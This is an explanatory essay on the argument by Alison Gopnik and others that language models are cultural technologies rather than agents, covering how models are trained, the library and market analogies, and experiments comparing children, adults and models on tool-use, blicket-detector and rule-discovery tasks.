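# Cognitive scientists on language models as cultural technologies rather than agents

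## What it means to call a language model a cultural technology

A large language model is a statistical model that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since 2022 the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik has argued that language models are cultural technologies, which give people access to what other people already know, as writing, print and library catalogues do. She argues that it is wrong to think of them as artificial minds, as people mostly do in public debates about how intelligent they are and whether they could become dangerous.

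The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the psychologist Gary Marcus have separately arrived at related doubts. How well each of these views has held up depends on exactly what it claims and on how developers build the systems, because the methods have changed considerably since Gopnik first wrote about language models.

### How developers train a language model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict human text. A program gives the model part of a passage and has it assign a probability to every word (strictly, every token, which may be a word or part of one) that could come next. Suppose the passage so far is "The library closes at" and the next word in the original is "six". The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that "six" would get a slightly higher probability there. Over the whole collection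 of text, training aims to maximize the sum of log p(next word | all the words before it), which statisticians call fitting by maximum likelihood.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025) explains in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* that a language model responds to a prompt with a sample from the text that would probably follow it. The model also smooths, treating some contexts that look different as if they were alike. Smoothing is why a model can give a sensible reply to a prompt that occurs nowhere in its training text, but it also loses detail.

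A pretrained model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions, so developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for their results. In the older version, people rate the model's answers. Developers usually train a second model on those ratings to score new answers, then adjust the language model towards answers that score well. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, put the number of raters in the tens of thousands. Raters disagree and make mistakes, and according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), much of the statistical difficulty is in inferring what people actually prefer from noisy ratings.

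A newer version replaces the rater with an automatic check, such as a set of software tests or a known answer to a math problem. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on producing such training problems at scale, describes the cycle. The training program draws a question Q, and the model generates a group of candidate answers, a₁ to a_G. A verifier V then gives each answer a reward, r = V(a), of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The program changes the model's parameters to make the answers that passed more probable and those that failed less probable, then repeats the cycle with another question.

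DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that works through problems in intermediate steps before it answers, learned partly in this way. Finding answers to reward can be difficult, because nearly every candidate may fail on a hard problem. The checks also measure only a narrow kind of quality. They suit mathematics and programming but not a letter of condolence, which is why *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the method as a complement to human ratings and not a replacement.

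The newer method matters for Gopnik's argument because its automatic check rewards a correct answer whether or not anyone has ever written that answer down. Pretraining rewards the model for matching what somebody wrote, and training on human ratings rewards it for producing what somebody likes. The newer method depends less on existing human knowledge, but people still choose the problems or write the software that generates them, and the model has already been trained on a large amount of human text.

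### Two meanings of "agent"

Engineers call a language model an "AI agent" when a program runs it in a loop with tools and some form of memory. To fix a software bug, for example, the model produces text that the program treats as a command, such as one to run a test. The program runs the test and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then produces another command based on that result, perhaps an edit to the code, and the loop continues until the test passes or the budget runs out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large panel of experts, defines AI agents by their ability to act in the world with limited human oversight.

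Psychologists use "agent" in a more demanding sense. Farrell and colleagues describe humans and other animals as intelligent agents because they perceive and act on a changing external world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and devise new goals.

By that standard an AI agent is a mixed case. It receives results from outside and changes course when a test fails, but usually only the text of its working notes changes. The model's parameters, which hold what it learned in training, stay the same until developers train a new version. In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, the political scientist Henry Farrell emphasizes this gap, writing that language models lack direct feedback between contact with physical reality and updating, and so are poorly placed to learn by experiment. The gap is real, but it is doubtful that it settles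 the matter, since people with profound amnesia cannot form lasting memories of new events either, and nobody concludes that they have no goals. A stronger objection may be that an AI agent ordinarily gets its goal from a user.

Shalizi goes further than Farrell. He denies that language models have beliefs, desires or intentions, or even goals in the way that a thermostat has one. Telling a model to "be an agent" only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. A thermostat is a low standard for having a goal, since it only measures a room's temperature and acts to bring it closer to a set value. A bare model that produces one continuation and stops does not meet that standard, but a model in a loop that edits code until a test passes does, at least in its outward behaviour. Shalizi's claim could therefore be true of the language model but false of the AI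 agent that engineers build around it.

Much of the dispute comes from this double meaning. Gopnik never denied that software can carry out tasks, so the fact that companies sell AI agents does not show that she is wrong. Likewise, a psychologist's conclusion that the models are not agents is no reason to expect an AI agent to fail at a long and complicated job.

### Writing, print and the library catalogue

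Every technology is cultural in a loose sense, because people teach one another how to make and use it. Shalizi reserves the term "cultural technology" for technologies that change how knowledge passes from person to person. Electricity transformed daily life, but it doesn't fit this definition because a power line does not carry one person's knowledge to another.

Writing is one example of a cultural technology. Gopnik, in *The Wall Street Journal Columns*, describes a grandmother who passes on a cooking technique. She can tell her granddaughter in speech, but writing also lets her reach strangers who live hundreds of years later and hundreds of miles away. Print then let many people receive the same information at the same time. Library indexes and catalogues let readers find the right page among millions, and Gopnik counts them as essential to the growth of science even though they added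 no facts about the world. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, point out that these technologies also compress and organise what they carry, so the ability to summarise does not by itself set language models apart from earlier cultural technologies.

The models extend the series by giving people access to the contents of billions of sentences at once. Shalizi observes that when a programmer asks a model how to write a search pattern for cleaning up a data file, the model is mediating between the programmer and the people who used to answer such questions on the web forum Stack Overflow.

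The comparison with a library is weaker on how the systems operate. A card catalogue returns a card that a librarian typed, whereas a language model composes new sentences. Gopnik acknowledges this, writing that the models use other people's sentences to create new ones. Her argument rests on where the content comes from, and the comparison doesn't imply that the output can only be a copy.

People who call language models a cultural technology can still consider them important. The literary scholar Ted Underwood finds the label more positive than the view that the models are mere "parrots", which feign intelligence from a large stock of templates. Gopnik thinks that cultural technologies change the world more than individual agents do, for good and ill. Cheap printing let Benjamin Franklin spread democratic ideas in pamphlets, but it also spread a great deal of libel and obscenity in France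 before the Revolution. Societies had to invent libel laws, fact-checkers and privacy rules in response, and Gopnik expects language models to need similar new institutions.

### Gopnik, Mitchell and Marcus

Gopnik teaches psychology at the University of California, Berkeley, where she also has an affiliation in philosophy. She is an originator of the "theory theory", which holds that children learn much as scientists do, by forming theories about how things work and revising them when the evidence contradicts them. Much of her laboratory work is about how young children learn what causes what.

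Her account of language models comes directly from that research. Yiu and colleagues distinguish imitation, which reuses what others already know, from innovation, which produces new knowledge through contact with a changing world. Imitation succeeds when the copy is faithful, whether or not the original was true. Innovation has to solve what they call the inverse problem, which means inferring the structure of the world from the data it produces. Culture needs innovation to create things worth copying and imitation to pass them on, so that each generation doesn't start from nothing. Yiu and colleagues classify language models as very powerful imitation engines.

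Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, studies how people and programs form abstractions and draw analogies. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's podcast *The Joy of x*, she acknowledged what neural networks had accomplished but argued that AI research would benefit most from exchanging ideas with the study of cognition in living brains. Marcus trained as a developmental psychologist and studied how children acquire the rules of language. He has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise badly to cases unlike their training examples, and that a dependable system would also need explicit symbols and rules.

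Gopnik thinks it is a mistake to ask whether a language model is intelligent. Mitchell thinks the question is a good one but that the usual tests are a poor way to answer it. Marcus mostly answers no and blames the models' design. A new model that reasoned well about unfamiliar problems would immediately challenge Marcus's view. Mitchell would want to know how the model got its answers, and Gopnik could still reply that it had found them in text that people had already written.

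### From a newspaper column to "Gopnikism"

In the summer of 2022 a Google engineer announced that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, had become sentient. Gopnik responded in a July column for the *Wall Street Journal*. She argued that intelligence and agency were "the wrong categories" for such models, and so rejected both sides of the debate over whether they were really smart or only good at double-talk. She wrote that people are natural animists who see agency in rivers, clouds and dishwashers, so they readily see it in a machine that talks.

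The same column mentions an experiment in which four-year-olds worked out an unfamiliar machine and GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, failed to. If intelligence is the wrong category for language models, as the column argues, it is not obvious why anyone should test them for it. Yiu and colleagues gave a reason the following year. They use the models to find out which human abilities can arise from cultural transmission alone. A model's success at a task suggests that imitation is enough for it, while a failure may mean that the ability requires contact with the world.

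This is a sensible research strategy, but it makes the framing hard to refute. Whenever a model passes a test it used to fail, a defender of the framing can reclassify that ability from innovation to something imitation can achieve.

Gopnik returned to the theme in late 2022 in *Children, Creativity, and the Real Key to Intelligence*, a column she wrote as president of the Association for Psychological Science. It opens with a four-year-old who notices the clock at the top of Berkeley's bell tower and decides that somebody put it there so that children could not reach it and break it. When GPT-3 was asked why the clock was there, its answer was that the clock was there to tell the time. Gopnik attributes the difference to children building abstract theories of the world and actively exploring it to learn more, which the models did not do. In both of her 2022 essays, she describes the models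 as working by predicting the next few words. That was a fair summary then, but it is incomplete for models that have since trained on automatic checks.

Shalizi believes he coined the nickname "Gopnikism" in late 2022 or early 2023, though he allows that he may have picked it up from someone else, most plausibly Farrell. By August 2025 Farrell was using it for one of four ways to think about language models as cultural technologies. The second, interactionism, is about how human minds receive what the models produce. The third, structuralism, treats language as a system whose workings do not depend on reference to the world. The fourth compares the models' behaviour to role play. Structuralists draw no sharp line between passing on culture and discovering something new, so a person can accept the label "cultural technology" without accepting Gopnik's view of what the models are unable to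 do.

Gopnik presented the argument to AI researchers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in her lecture *The Golem vs. Stone Soup* (2024). The golem is a clay figure that comes to life and, in many versions of the legend, escapes control. In the stone soup story, travellers claim that they can make soup from stones, and the villagers gradually add the carrots, onions and chicken that make it good. The John Templeton Foundation reported that, at a later event, she used the two stories to say that people fear a golem when they actually have soup. Farrell and Shalizi restated the position in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, where they call it a "category error" to think that large models are on the way to becoming agents with motives of their own.

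### Five claims

The framing combines several claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others. For example, a student who learned everything from books can still discover something, so the origin of a model's knowledge does not determine the limits of what it can discover.

The source claim is that models' abilities derive from human-made text and human feedback. This is the moral of the stone soup story, in which the villagers stand for the millions of people who wrote, labelled and rated the material. Abilities that came mainly from a training signal no person wrote or rated would count against the claim. Training with automatic checks makes this a realistic possibility, although a defender of the claim can point to the human text that the models also learned from.

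The novelty claim is that models recombine existing knowledge and cannot make real discoveries. Gopnik writes in the Association for Psychological Science column that they summarise knowledge and do not create it. A correct and important result would count against this claim if it was absent from the training text and experts in the field could not attribute it to routine recombination. Passing a test would not be enough, for the reason given above. Farrell and colleagues hold a milder view. They allow that models might reveal patterns in human knowledge that no individual could see, and so serve as maps for human explorers.

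The agency claim is that models have no goals, beliefs or intentions of their own. Behaviour would count against this claim if it kept heading for the same outcome around obstacles, by means that nobody specified, and if observers could predict it better by assuming a goal than by any other method. When someone at the Templeton event asked Gopnik what would change her mind, she described a system that explored the external world by itself and changed what it thought as a result. She said that would be more like the intelligence of a two-year-old.

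The trajectory claim is a forecast that more data and computing power will not turn such models into agents or general intelligence. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not be an agent. Their claim is about "scaling", by which they mean making current designs bigger. Evidence that larger models of the same basic design were coming steadily closer to meeting the psychological definition of an agent would count against it. People could disagree about what "the same design" covers. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the expert assessment, recent gains come increasingly from training after the pretraining stage. If agents emerge from that work, Gopnik's side can say that scaling alone did not produce them. Their critics can answer that the language model at the centre is still the kind of system that was not supposed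 to lead to agents.

The last claim, about risk, is that worry about superintelligent agents distracts from the real dangers of these systems. In 2022 Gopnik called such worries "at the least, overblown". She later told the Templeton Foundation's reporter that the golem story draws attention away from the real problems. To address those, she proposed liability for misinformation, payment for the people whose work trains the models, and limits on the power of the few companies that own them. Some of her listeners that evening thought she was underestimating the danger, but she said she did not mean to play down the stakes. The risk claim does not follow from the agency claim, because software can do great damage without believing or wanting anything, as computer viruses do. The risk claim would be weakened if a system caused serious harm by pursuing an outcome nobody had asked for, or if evidence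 showed that concern about such systems had helped governments act on the nearer dangers as well.

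## Children and language models on new tools and unknown machines

Gopnik and her colleagues have tested the novelty claim by giving language models and young children the same problems. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023), the published version of the preprint that classified the models as imitation engines, describes two experiments. The first task was to choose a household object that could stand in for a missing tool, and the second was to work out what makes an unfamiliar machine light up. Young children did well at both, and the language models of 2023 did worse, although GPT-4 came close to the children on the tool task. Researchers have since tried newer models on new and sometimes harder versions of both tasks.

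### Transmission and truth

Yiu and colleagues relate the contrast between imitation and innovation to one between transmission and truth-seeking. Transmission means passing on beliefs and skills faithfully, whether or not they are correct, while truth-seeking means testing them against the world and revising them when the evidence contradicts them.

Imitation and innovation can conflict. Children who watch an adult perform a complicated sequence of actions often copy all of it, including steps that do nothing, which psychologists call overimitation. This helps pass a skill on intact, but a child who copies this way has not learned which steps matter, so cannot adapt the sequence when circumstances change.

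Yiu and colleagues classed language models as transmitting knowledge because nothing in pretraining rewards a model for checking whether what people wrote is true. The argument applies less well to models that developers also train with automatic checks. Yiu and colleagues did allow that reinforcement learning systems which act on a world and build models of it are solving something like the inverse problem, but they considered such systems very different from the typical language model of the time.

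They also describe imitation as interpolation, which applies existing knowledge to cases within the range of what people already know, and innovation as extrapolation, which goes beyond that range. In their example of a new action that needs no great innovation, a person who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf infers that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. These terms are loose, since a statistician could fairly call this inference extrapolation because the taller ladder is outside the range of ladders the person has seen. The theory needs a way to distinguish a short step beyond existing knowledge from a long one, and the experiments provide only examples of the difference.

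### Drawing a circle without a compass

In the tool experiment, participants had to achieve a goal without the usual tool. For example, they had to draw a circle without a compass, and could choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is associated with the compass but doesn't help draw a circle. The teapot has little in common with a compass, but a person can trace its round base. The stove is irrelevant.

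A control question asked which of the same objects would "go best" with the compass, and the expected answer was the ruler. Someone who always picks the associated object will therefore do well on the control and badly on the problem, while someone who always picks the odd-looking object will do the reverse.

Forty-two children aged three to seven watched the problems as animations, and 30 adults also took part. (A conference abstract of the same study, *Discovering New Functions in Everyday Tools by Children, Adults and LLM's*, reports 40 adults, and Yiu and colleagues describe the work as ongoing.) The researchers then gave five language models the text of the problems. The order of the options sometimes changed a model's answer, so each model answered every problem six times, once for each possible order. The percentages below are average scores, and random guessing would score about 33%.

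| Participant | Association ("goes best with") | Innovation (solves the problem) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

The older OpenAI model text-davinci-003 scored far below chance on the innovation problems, as the theory predicts. A score that low means it consistently chose a wrong object rather than guessing at random. Yiu and colleagues report that the models typically chose the ruler.

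GPT-4 scored 9.3 points below the children, who scored 10.5 points below the adults, but these figures do not firmly show that children beat GPT-4 at this task. The published standard errors are 4.3 points for GPT-4 and 3.2 for the children, so the difference between them is about 1.7 standard errors. Researchers usually want about two before they treat a difference as real. This calculation is rough, because averaging a model over problems is not the same as averaging over people.

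Yiu and colleagues softened their claim as the models changed. In the preprint, which had no results for GPT-4, they called the models "much less capable than both adults and children". In the published paper they called them "less capable than humans", and the sentence about GPT-4 compares it only with adults. The title of the Association for Psychological Science's news release about the study, *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, is much more categorical than a score of 76% supports.

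*Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) comes closest to repeating the earlier study, using 20 new problems of the same kind. (An affordance is something that an object's properties allow a person to do with it.) One problem is to dig a hole without a spade. The right choice is a table tennis racket, and the other options include a rake and a wheelbarrow, which are merely associated with spades. In another problem, the answer is to carry water in a swimming cap. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4o performed on par with the human participants. It could not have learned the answers from the earlier study, because the problems were new. So the gap had closed for at least one model by early 2025.

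Choosing from a short list probably does not measure innovation, though. Yiu and colleagues used this format because young children find it hard to build a new tool from scratch. The children's 85% is therefore a score for recognising a solution among the options they were given. Outside the experiment, a person who needs to draw a circle has to pick out the teapot from everything else in the kitchen.

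The format also cannot show that the solution was new to whoever chose it. Many children have traced around a cup, and craft instructions often involve drawing around a plate. Using a teapot instead is a small change, perhaps no bigger than using a tall ladder instead of a short one. The success of the children, and later of GPT-4o, is therefore poor evidence that they innovate. The failure of text-davinci-003 is more informative, because a model that cannot make this small change is unlikely to manage a larger one.

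Later benchmarks require more than a choice. *CreativityBench* (2026) describes two of them. MacGyver poses everyday problems that require using objects in unconventional ways, and EscapeBench places a model in a simulated escape room, where it must explore to find unusual uses for objects. *CreativityBench* itself gives a model a set of objects, including distractors, and requires it to work out what they make possible. These benchmarks come closer to testing the ability that interested Yiu and colleagues, but most three-year-olds could not take part in them, so it becomes harder to compare models directly with children as the tests improve.

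### How a blicket detector works

The second experiment uses a blicket detector, a machine that Gopnik and the psychologist David Sobel introduced in 2000. It lights up and plays music when certain blocks, given the made-up name "blickets," are on it. The machine and the word are unfamiliar, so participants cannot rely on common knowledge, as they could with a light switch and a bulb.

The machine may follow either of two rules. Under the "any one" rule, which researchers call disjunctive, one blicket is enough to activate the machine. Under the "both" rule, which they call conjunctive, the machine needs two blickets together. A belief about which kind of rule applies is an overhypothesis. It greatly reduces the number of possibilities to consider, though it does not identify the blickets.

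Suppose a participant has a red, a blue and a green block, and knows that exactly two are blickets. There are three possible pairs and two possible rules, which makes six hypotheses. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for three tests, with the actual results in the last row.

| Hypothesis | Red alone | Red and blue | Blue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one; red and blue are blickets | on | on | on |
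| Any one; red and green | on | on | off |
| Any one; blue and green | off | on | on |
| Both; red and blue | off | on | off |
| Both; red and green | off | off | off |
| Both; blue and green | off | off | off |
| **What happened** | **off** | **on** | **off** |

The red block alone does nothing, which rules out two hypotheses and leaves four. Red and blue together turn the machine on, which leaves two. Either one block is enough and the blickets are blue and green, or the machine needs two blocks and the blickets are red and blue. A participant who assumes that one block is enough will stop here and wrongly conclude that red is not a blicket. Blue alone also does nothing, so the machine needs two blocks and the blickets are red and blue.

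Researchers can measure the information a test provides as log₂(N/M) bits, where N is the number of hypotheses that fit the evidence before the test and M is the number that fit it afterwards. The three tests provided log₂(6/4) ≈ 0.58 bits, then 1 bit, then 1 bit. The total is log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits, exactly the amount needed to identify one hypothesis out of six.

### What children did, and what models made of their evidence

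Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, describe the children's version, which used a virtual detector on a screen. Children aged four to six first saw demonstrations on two machines. For some children, the demonstrations showed that one machine followed the "any one" rule and the other the "both" rule, while for the rest they left the rules unclear. Every child then played freely with a third machine and three new blocks, and afterwards said whether each block was a blicket. The researchers did not ask for the rule itself. According to *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), it is difficult to get a meaningful answer to that question from children.

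Even four-year-olds explored the machine without prompting, worked out which blocks were blickets and used them to turn it on. The researchers then described the children's tests to several language models and asked, for example, whether the red block was a blicket. The models did not arrive at the correct overhypotheses. Yiu and colleagues give no scores for this, but *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) reports that Google's LaMDA scored 3.42 on a simple question about one gear pushing another, and between 0.44 and 1.12 on questions about the two blicket rules. The researchers suggested that this ability may require exploring the real world and "cannot simply be learned from language".

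Reinforcement learning programs struggled, as language models did. Kosoy and colleagues trained the programs on the detector for up to three million steps. The programs did well on machines they had trained on but poorly when the test included arrangements missing from their training. The researchers caution that the programs may have had too few arrangements to learn from.

One of their results bears more directly on the theory. They trained a program to learn from records of other programs' tests, which is a form of imitation. When the records came from a program that acted at random and often stopped early, the imitator earned an average reward of 0.16, where 3 meant it had identified every blicket. When the random program had to make at least 15 tests before it stopped, the imitator earned 2.37. The imitator did much better when its data contained more exploration, even though that exploration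 was random and another program had done it.

The comparison with children was flawed because the children chose their own tests, while the language models read a record of tests that somebody else had chosen. Gopnik's own group has since shown that relying on such a record seriously handicaps people.

### Models that run their own experiments

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, including Gopnik, gave 306 adults a detector with four objects. They renamed the blickets "nexioms" so nobody could draw on earlier blicket studies. A third chose their own tests and saw the results. Another third only watched a partner's tests. The rest proposed tests but saw the results of a partner's tests instead of their own.

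When the machine needed both nexioms, 69% of the adults who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched and 12% of those who proposed tests without seeing the results. If the language models of 2022 were like adults in this respect, giving them a finished record was a poor way to find out what they could do.

The 2026 study let six models choose their own tests. Each model had 24 attempts under each rule, and an attempt counted as correct only if the model named exactly the right objects and the right rule.

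| Participant | "Both" rule | "Any one" rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Adults running their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |

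GPT-5's result is stronger than Samiei and colleagues suggest. They describe its accuracy as close to that of adults, but on the harder rule it scored 25 points above the average adult. They also say that even strong models generally remain below the top human performers on the "both" rule, but they define top performers as people who got everything right, six under each rule, so no model could have beaten them. In its successful attempts, GPT-5 used 10.4 tests on average, compared with 11.2 for successful adults and 8.5 for the top six. Its 24 attempts covered only six arrangements of objects, each repeated four times with the randomness in the model's output turned off, so they provide less evidence than 24 independent attempts would. Even so, GPT-5 was clearly no worse at this task than most adults.

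The other models are a reason for caution, because most of them did much worse on the "both" rule, as adults do. In earlier studies where participants only watched, preschool children accepted that rule more readily than adults, who tend to assume that one cause is enough. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) reports that GX-Chen and colleagues found the same bias in language models in 2025. This gives the source claim some support, since models trained on text that adults wrote seem to have acquired an adult bias. It is not evidence that the models merely imitate, because adults with the same bias can make discoveries.

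### When the rule changes

Alderete and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Amigo AI, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on detectors with up to five blocks. It was right every time on the two standard rules. The task description gave these as the two possible rules, so the model had to choose between overhypotheses but did not have to think of them. But it had to name both the rule and the blickets, which is more than the researchers had asked of the children.

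The standard task no longer separated good performance from bad, so Alderete and colleagues made it harder by changing the rule partway through, without telling the model that the rule had changed or that it could. In one version, blocks A and B together turn the machine on a few times and then stop working, and from then on block C works alone. The model has to give up an explanation it has already confirmed. Without help, it gave the right final answer in 96 of 110 runs. In 12 of the 14 failures, it answered before seeing any evidence of the change. It was right in 79 of the 81 runs in which it did see such evidence.

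A harder version required three particular blocks together after the change. The model was right in 22 of the 30 runs in which it encountered evidence of the new rule. In the other eight it named all five blocks, which suggests that it detected the change but did not narrow down the cause. Alderete and colleagues then gave it a written plan to test single objects, then combinations, then evaluate the hypotheses, and then verify. With the plan it was right in 31 of 33 runs.

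They present these results as evidence that current AI agents cannot revise the range of hypotheses they consider, and that an added structure like theirs can give them this ability. The second claim is plausible, although the sample is small and the structure is their own design. The first is hard to reconcile with their data, in which the unaided model recovered from the hidden change most of the time. It had trouble in two other conditions. When the right blocks worked only 70% of the time, it was correct in about 77% of runs, and the added structure did not help. When the order of placing the blocks mattered, it succeeded in only 20% of runs in the main comparison, although it had done almost perfectly in an earlier version of that task.

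### Testing a guess by trying to break it

A good experimenter looks for results that would prove a guess wrong. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other triples. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and proposed 8, 10, 12. The rule was any three increasing numbers, so 8, 10, 12 fitted it too and they learned very little. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would have shown them that their guess was too narrow. Of the 29 participants, 21 eventually found the rule, but only six got it right the first time they announced an answer.

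Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave eleven model configurations a similar game with a range of hidden rules. For each configuration, they divided the number of tests that did not fit its current guess by the number that did. Among Wason's participants, this ratio was 1.79 for those who were right first time and 0.24 for the others. Without special instructions, the models' ratios ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so they all mostly looked for confirmation. Their success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest model answering without written reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Looking for confirmation can work when the true rule is narrower than the guess, because a test that fits the guess can then refute it. But it is a poor strategy for broad rules, which Jhaveri and colleagues mostly used.

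Prompts that psychologists had developed to help people with this task also helped the models. For the six configurations that reasoned in writing before answering, average success rose from 42% to 56%. One of these prompts tells the model to try something opposite to its last test. It raised Qwen3-32B's score from 57% to 86% on a version of the blicket task with four or eight objects. The scoring on this version was lenient, since a model could guess up to 45 times per game and any correct guess counted.

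Jhaveri and colleagues then trained models to reproduce, word by word, the tests that the models themselves or larger ones had proposed in the number game under the helpful prompt. Models trained on their own tests did better on blicket machines, which the training had not included. The smaller of these models also became better at correcting its mistakes in mathematics. Given several attempts, it solved 60% of the problems from a difficult competition, up from 33%.

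This complicates the distinction between imitation and innovation, because the models were trained by imitation and learned a better way of finding things out. People learn to experiment in much the same way, since science students copy their teachers' methods before they discover anything. The plan that helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also human know-how, supplied as text. Gopnik's side can fairly say that the method came from people, but a method of discovery can be passed on as text, so contact with the world is not the only way to acquire one.

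### Whether text is a fair test

The models received their problems as text, while the children saw animations and pressed buttons. For the tool problems, Yiu and colleagues reply that children also succeeded in later work when they had only a text description. That result addresses the objection that the pictures gave the answers away, but not the objection that children have handled real cups and rulers for years. According to the theory, the comparison is meant to show what a learner can achieve from text without such experience, so the models' lack of it is a deliberate part of the design.

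Text may even make the blicket task easier for a language model. The model only needs to know which blocks were on the machine and whether it lit up, and a sentence conveys that completely. It does not have to recognise the blocks or place them by hand. Kosoy and colleagues gave their reinforcement learning programs symbols instead of images because having to learn to see as well would have put the programs at a significant disadvantage. Good results in a text version are therefore little evidence that a model could investigate a real machine on a table.

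A more serious problem is that models can practice the task. Yiu and colleagues noticed in 2023 that some models cited the group's own blicket articles as the source of their answers. The task has since become training material. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of programs that generate automatically checked problems for reinforcement learning, includes one that produces blicket puzzles with correct answers and uses the word "blicket". Calling the objects nexioms prevents a model from looking up an answer by name, but a model that has solved thousands of puzzles with the same kind of logic may still do well because of that practice.

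Practice can't easily explain everything, because the hidden change of rule was a new condition and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly handled it. But the blicket detector originally appealed to researchers because nobody had seen anything like it, which is still true of most four-year-olds but no longer true of language models.

### What "(yet)" conceded

The full title of the 2023 paper refers to what children can do that the models "Cannot (Yet)". The preprint's title ended with a question mark. Yiu and colleagues used "yet" to concede that a different kind of system might succeed, not to suggest that larger models would soon catch up. They compared scaling to trying to reach the moon by building the tallest tower. They asked whether engineers could design a system that explores the world actively and out of its own motivation, as children do.

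By 2026 some language models had passed the standard blicket task, and GPT-4o had matched people on tool problems when prompted to reason step by step. A defender of the theory can say that these models had the kind of help that the theory says they need. Developers now train many models with automatic checks, and in the newer studies the models chose tests and saw the results, as AI agents do. On this view the successes show that interaction matters, as Gopnik had said, and they don't contradict the paper, which said only that models could not do these things "yet".

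This has some support, but it does not fit all of the evidence. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which Jhaveri and colleagues ran without written reasoning, solved 78% of their blicket games. A model from the same family that was trained to reason in writing solved only 41%. The successful models also kept the same parameters throughout each game, and they explored because a prompt told them to. The suggestion that this kind of causal learning cannot come from language looks much weaker than it did in 2023, at least for machines that can be described in a few sentences. It is harder to say which part of the training made the difference, because no study has compared otherwise identical models with and without each stage.

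Nobody has repeated the original comparison between children and language models with models from 2025 or 2026. Samiei and colleagues compared models with adults, and Alderete and colleagues had no human participants. The newer studies also leave out the part of the children's experiment that mattered most to the theory, in which a child could learn from two machines what kind of rule to expect from a third. Alderete and colleagues reset the model's memory after every game, and they say the next step is to test learning across games.

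None of these tasks can settle the novelty claim by itself, because the experimenter always knows the answer already. A model that works out how a blicket machine operates has discovered something new only to itself. Mathematical problems that no person had solved are a more direct test. The experiments do show that some language models can now, to a useful degree, choose informative tests and abandon a failed explanation, an ability that Yiu and colleagues had treated as the mark of a truth-seeking system.

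## The 2025 Science article and the comparison with markets and libraries

The experiments with children and models bear mainly on the novelty claim. In a short policy essay in *Science* in March 2025, Gopnik, Farrell, Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans made the broader case against treating language models as agents, arguing that large models are cultural and social technologies. The essay reports no experiments. Of the four, only Gopnik is a cognitive scientist, and much of the argument comes from the study of markets and bureaucracies. The claim that models are not agents rests instead on a definition from psychology and a description of how developers train the models.

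### The argument in four steps

Farrell and colleagues begin by noting that large societies depend on summaries. They use "social technology" to mean an arrangement that coordinates many people by summarising information about them, such as a market, a bureaucracy or an election. They take their account of prices from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In his example, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

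These summaries are lossy, meaning that they leave out details nobody can recover from them. Two towns with the same average income, for example, may have very different numbers of poor people. Leaving out detail makes a summary manageable, but sometimes the missing detail matters. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building. Farrell and colleagues regard a large model as a lossy summary of its training text and images. It can also rearrange what it summarises, for example by putting an ornate passage into plain language.

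The second step explains why people see these systems as agents instead. Markets and states are hard to think about, so people often picture them as agents, and the law treats companies as persons for some purposes. Stories have always used invented characters to pass on information, and Farrell and colleagues call chatbots "the successor to Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit". Farrell adds a possible cause of the animism that Gopnik had described, citing the anthropologist Scott Atran, who thinks belief in gods is partly a by-product of an oversensitive mental mechanism for detecting predators, protectors and prey. This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a chatbot is somebody, but it does not show that the feeling is wrong, because an oversensitive mechanism also responds to real agents.

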